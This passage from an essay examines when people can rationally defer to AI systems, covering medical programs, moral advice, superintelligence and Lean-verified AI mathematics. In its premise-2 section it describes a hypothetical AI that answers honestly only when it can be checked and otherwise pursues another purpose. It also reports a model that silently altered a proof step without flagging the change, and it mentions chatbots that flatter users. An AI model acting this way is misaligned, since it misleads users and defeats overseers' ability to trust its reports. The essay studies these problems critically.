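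### What a community can lose

Hila thinks the most serious harm is to communities. No one can understand the reasons for more than a small part of what she believes, so a community's knowledge depends on a division of labour. Each person is supposed to understand the reasons in her own field and monitor the reliability of sources in others. If engineers stop understanding why their standards are safe, commuters have less reason to trust them, even though the commuters are doing nothing differently.

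Hila argues that language models threaten this arrangement *because* they are reliable. People who can get correct answers without understanding them have less incentive to learn. As more people stop learning, fewer can correct mistakes or supervise the systems, and the general standard falls. Less is then expected of each person, since nobody expects them to understand what their colleagues don't. Models are also trained on what people have written, so a community that reasons less eventually produces worse training material.

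Hila adds that language models only transmit what people have already justified. That claim looks wrong now that AI systems contribute to solving open mathematical problems, but most of his argument doesn't depend on it. A community that gets true theorems from machines without understanding them has still lost something, and it will find it harder to notice if one of the theorems is about the wrong thing.

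He has no data on whether this is happening, and he suggests it could be stopped because stagnating knowledge will give people new incentives to reason for themselves. That seems plausible for visible failures, such as collapsed bridges. It is less reassuring where nobody would notice the stagnation, or where the people who could have restarted the work have retired.

If Hila is right, individuals can each defer to AI rationally and still produce a bad result together. His remedy puts most of the burden on people with professional responsibility. A commuter may trust the engineers responsible for a bridge, but an engineer who accepts a chatbot's figure for the bridge's load without checking it is failing at the part of her work that other people rely on her to do.

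A related worry is that people who defer to the same few systems will make the same mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25 doctors each judge lesions correctly 80% of the time and a program does so 95% of the time. Any doctor who defers to the program cuts her error rate from 20% to 5%. But if the doctors' errors were independent, a majority vote of all 25 would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If they all defer, they will all be wrong about the same 5% of lesions, with no disagreement to alert anyone to the errors.

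Real doctors share training and habits, so their majority view would be less accurate than this. Relying on several AI systems would also help less than it seems, because different models tend to make the same errors. Even so, the example shows that the beliefs that are best for each doctor individually can leave the group less able to discover its mistakes. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre on the Polish study raises the same concern, that a biased AI left unsupervised could make its mistakes "at a massive scale".

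Doctors can reduce this danger without holding less accurate beliefs. Each doctor could record her own reading before she sees the program's verdict, then believe the program. The hospital would keep 25 separate opinions to compare with the program's, and each patient would still get the more accurate verdict. Huang's simulated scientists benefited in a similar way when they waited before consulting one another. The main drawback is that the extra readings take time, and hospitals often buy these programs to save time.

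### Calculators, maps and specialists

A sceptic could reply that people have had these fears before. They worried that calculators would ruin people's arithmetic and that maps and satellite navigation would weaken their sense of direction. Similarly, anyone who relies on a doctor gives up learning to treat herself. Most people seem content with these trade-offs. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They say that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her, or to act on her values.

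This is a good answer to the claim that every loss of self-reliance is a loss of autonomy, but it works less well against worries about retained control, because the older cases come with checks that AI advice may lack. A shopper who mistypes a price can usually see that the total is far too high. A driver whose map is wrong finds out when the road isn't there. But if a chatbot wrongly tells the woman that her two drugs are safe together, she may take them for months without learning of the mistake, and even if she falls ill, she may not suspect the drugs.

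Deferring to an AI system is most like deferring to a specialist, since a patient can't check her doctor's diagnosis any better than a chatbot's. But when patients stopped treating themselves, medical skill became concentrated in doctors, who can give second opinions and catch one another's mistakes. If doctors defer to a program as their patients defer to them, there may be nobody left to give an independent second opinion.

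A lost skill matters mainly if someone needs it to notice that the tool has failed. Few people need long division for that, because a rough estimate will expose most slips on a calculator. Somebody does need to be able to read an X-ray without the program, but not the patient, or even every doctor.

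## Questions on which no track record can be checked

A biopsy can show whether a doctor or a program misread a lesion, but some questions have no such test. Suppose a man promised his mother that he would never put her in a care home. She now has dementia, and he is exhausted. He asks a chatbot whether he may break his promise, and the answer is yes. No later event will show whether this answer is right.

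Part of his question is factual. Researchers can measure whether people with dementia fall less often in care homes than at home, and he can defer on that as he would on any medical matter. Philosophers call it *pure* moral deference when someone who already has the relevant facts takes another person's word for what is right. Many of them find this odd, although they see nothing odd in deferring to a dermatologist.

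Political questions often divide similarly into factual and moral parts. An adviser with a good record in economics may know how a rent cap would affect the number of homes to let. Whether protecting existing tenants justifies any loss of homes to let is partly a moral question. A chatbot that simply recommends the cap has answered both questions, and its record on the first can lead people to trust its answer to the second without good reason.

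### Pessimists and optimists about moral deference

The philosopher Alison Hills accepts that the man might come to *know* the answer by taking somebody's word for it, but objects that he wouldn't understand why it was right. Deference can leave people without understanding on any subject, but Hills thinks this matters more in ethics, because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Someone who acts on an adviser's word may not grasp those reasons. The man would also have to ask the chatbot again if the details changed, for example if his mother had a lucid week and begged to stay at home.

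This is a stronger objection to verdicts than to advice. The chatbot might point out that he made the promise in order to protect his mother from neglect, and that he is now too tired to look after her properly. He can weigh that himself, and if it persuades him, he acts on a reason he understands.

Sarah McGrath raises a problem that bears more directly on whether deference is warranted, which is that we have no independent way to check a moral adviser's reliability. We can check a weather forecaster's by looking outside, which takes no talent for forecasting. But someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice can compare its answers only with their own moral judgments, or with those of other people whose reliability is just as hard to establish.

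Suppose someone marks a chatbot on a hundred hard yes/no moral questions, using his own opinions as the answer key. Assume that the questions have right answers, that he gets 80% of them right, that the chatbot gets 95% right, and that their errors are independent. The chatbot will then agree with him 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), while an adviser no better than he is would agree with him only 68% of the time. So the check has some value, because the better adviser gets the higher mark. But a chatbot that always told him what he already thought would score 100%. The ranking also depends on the errors being independent, and a chatbot that learned from the writings of his own society may share many of his mistakes.

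Optimists reply that moral deference is common and often sensible. Paulina Sliwa points out that people ask friends for moral advice when they have reason to doubt their own judgment. The man wants his evenings back, so a friend with nothing at stake may see his duty more clearly than he does. David Enoch argues that if someone else is more likely to be right, a person who insists on deciding for himself exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. The mother would suffer if her son got this wrong, and she might reasonably care more about that than about his moral understanding.

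Enoch's argument seems a good answer to Hills, but it doesn't help much with McGrath's problem, because it assumes that someone else is more likely to be right. The man has some grounds for thinking this about an old friend. He has seen how she treats people, whether she admits her faults, and whether she keeps to her principles when she loses something by it. This is evidence that she takes moral questions seriously, though it doesn't prove that her moral opinions are true. A chatbot has no comparable history. He could describe the case to it from his mother's side, as the tenant could pose as his landlord, but this would test only whether the chatbot flatters the person asking.

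### What ratings of AI moral advice measure

People seem to like the moral advice that chatbots give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another part of the study, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though by small margins. They also agreed with the model's judgments more often than with other people's.

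The published title refers only to *perceived* expertise. An earlier preprint, quoted in Scientific American, included the stronger claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings don't support that claim, because they measure only what the audience thought of the answers. A track record compares an adviser's answers with an answer key that doesn't depend on the audience's opinion. Without such a key, McGrath's problem arises again, with 900 people in place of one.

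Agreement with the public is an especially poor sign of moral insight. Suppose that on every dilemma 70% of people take one side and 30% the other. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, so it will look wiser than the average human. In a society that accepted slavery, the program would have got this score by defending slavery. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes the same point about arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to math questions would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

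A model's writing style can also raise its ratings. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in which 286 participants compared ten pairs of moral evaluations, one in each pair written by a university student and the other by an AI. Participants tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to the way the models write. Appiah sets a much higher standard than a student does, but a liking for the model's style could have raised its ratings in the comparison with him too.

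### Deferring to a superintelligence

Other questions may have definite answers that no human can assess. For example, an AI might design a financial system for the next century and support it with an argument too long for anyone to read. *Principle of epistemic deference*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum by Pablo, Leo and MichaelA, describes a rule for such cases from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Under the principle, humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours.

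Anyone who wants to apply this to an actual machine needs three premises:

1. The system is more likely than we are to be right about the question at hand.
2. What it tells us matches what it has worked out.
3. We can identify a system that meets these two conditions.

The principle is roughly premise 1. Because it includes the words "whenever feasible", it could be true even if the other two premises are false, and it would then give us no reason to believe any machine we ever build.

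A system's record on easier questions can be evidence that it is reliable on questions people can't check. If it had solved every engineering problem that people were able to check, it would be strange if its ability ended exactly where our ability to check does. This evidence is weaker for ethics, because it isn't obvious that skill at engineering helps anyone find moral truths, or that such truths exist.

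Premise 2 is harder to support. A system that misreports one answer in a hundred at random has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of getting through a thousand checked questions without a misreport, so a perfect record of that length all but rules out such a system. But a system that reports truthfully whenever people can check its answer, and otherwise says whatever serves some other purpose, would have the same perfect record as an honest one. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is 1, so someone who started out 90% confident that the system was honest should still be 90% confident after any number of right answers. Gorin's would-be liar had the same kind of record after his two months of sensible advice.

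The second system could arise without anyone intending to build it. Trainers who can't check which answers are true can reward only answers that seem good to them, and a system could learn to produce those instead of true ones. Premise 2 doesn't require the system to have beliefs. For example, the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had internal probabilities that the models' explanations mostly didn't convey.

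Premise 3 has the same difficulties. To trust a system on uncheckable questions because of its record on checkable ones, we have to assume that it works the same way on both. The record can't establish this by itself, since every question in it was checkable. Such an assumption can be reasonable when we have other evidence for it. Patients assume that a surgeon is as careful when nobody is watching, but they know a good deal about how surgeons train and what motivates them. For an AI system, the evidence would have to come from knowledge of how it was trained or how it works internally.

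Testers can also gather indirect evidence by asking questions that look uncheckable to the system but whose answers they secretly hold, or by waiting, since some questions become checkable later, as Goldman's eclipse does. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in mathematics, noting in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts had commented, the company thought at least five were likely correct. Another, in which it had been confident, turned out to be wrong. Episodes like this test how far trust can extend beyond what people have checked so far, but not whether it can extend to questions that nobody will ever check.

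### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a person can accept an answer without trusting whoever produced it, even if few people, or none, could assess it unaided. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results from an internal model that the public couldn't use, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. A novice couldn't follow the arguments or test the model. But she has better grounds for believing some of these theorems than almost anything else an AI system might tell her, because they come with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, as do some of the solutions to Erdős's problems.

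A formal proof, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, reduces every line of an argument to very basic steps. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on the ability or honesty of the author, human or AI, so a novice needs none of the three premises above. She must still trust the checker, but it does one narrow task, and people have used it on many other proofs. She must also know that the file adds no axioms to make the proof easier and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author leave a step unproved.

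This method can work even on proofs that no person fully understands. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. Independent experts said they were satisfied with the company's work. Axiom Math says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

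#### What the checker leaves to trust

Even when a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the author's claim. Suppose someone announces a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If her file accidentally defines "prime" so that every odd number counts, the proof is easy, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept this proof, although it doesn't establish anything about real primes.

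Checking the formal statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. A novice still has to take a mathematician's word about those nine lines, but far more mathematicians can judge them than could judge the whole proof. However, when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the collection was released, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across it matched the manuscripts' claims.

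Passing the checker also doesn't show that the *written* proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and its proof passed. A reader who took the Lean certificate as a guarantee of the written argument would have accepted a false step.

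Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the written proof bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of another, but the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean code doesn't establish the written claim. They don't say the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A novice can reasonably believe the theorem without any special reason to believe a particular page of the paper.

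#### The unchecked manuscripts

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of results have a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Readers cannot judge the rest by the accuracy of these results, even though the same model produced both, because being wrong is one reason a result may lack such a proof. Suppose that 90 of 100 manuscripts are correct, and that people manage to formalise half of the correct ones and none of the others. All 45 formalised manuscripts are then correct, but the remaining 55 include all ten incorrect ones, an error rate of 18%.

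The figures are invented, but OpenAI did have to withdraw three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't verified.

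He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the release includes only 372. Failures elsewhere don't weaken a sound Lean proof, but they could matter a great deal when judging an unchecked manuscript. If the model often produced convincing but faulty proofs, and people caught only some of them, others probably remain in the collection.

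In late October OpenAI announced another proof, about the mathematical theory behind much of particle physics, but kept its 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Until the proof is released, everyone else can rely only on the company's word and whatever the committee is willing to say, which is ordinary deference to an expert source.

### Why ethics and long-range policy have no proof checker

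Lean works because mathematicians agree about what counts as a valid step, and mostly about which axioms to start from. Someone could write a moral argument in Lean too. It might start from the premise that a promise binds only while keeping it serves the person it was made to, add that keeping this one no longer serves the man's mother, and conclude that he may break it. Lean would accept that argument, but it would also accept one that started from the premise that a promise binds until the other person releases you, and concluded that he must keep it. Both arguments are valid, and people who disagree about the promise disagree about which premise to start from.

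A mathematician can avoid a similar dispute by claiming only that a theorem follows from certain axioms. The man can't do that, because he has to decide what to do with his mother. He would also find it harder than a mathematician to state his claim formally, since there is no standard definition of what "serves" a person with dementia. A checker could still help him by exposing a hidden premise or a contradiction. But he would have to judge the premises himself or defer to someone about them, and McGrath's problem would apply to that person as well.

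Many of the premises behind long-range policy are factual, and time could in principle settle them. But suppose a system recommends a plan for a city's next fifty years. The city can try only one plan, it has no identical city that followed another plan to compare itself with, and thousands of other events will affect the outcome. The results will also arrive too late to help whoever had to choose. Even then, people would need to agree on what counted as success, which is partly a moral question.

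An AI system that recommends a fifty-year plan for a city could publish forecasts for the coming year, which anyone could score. A poor score would be a good reason to reject the plan, but a good score would show only that the system can predict how a city changes over twelve months. To trust it about the other forty-nine years, the city would have to assume that the same methods work over that longer period, which nobody can check before the decision is due.
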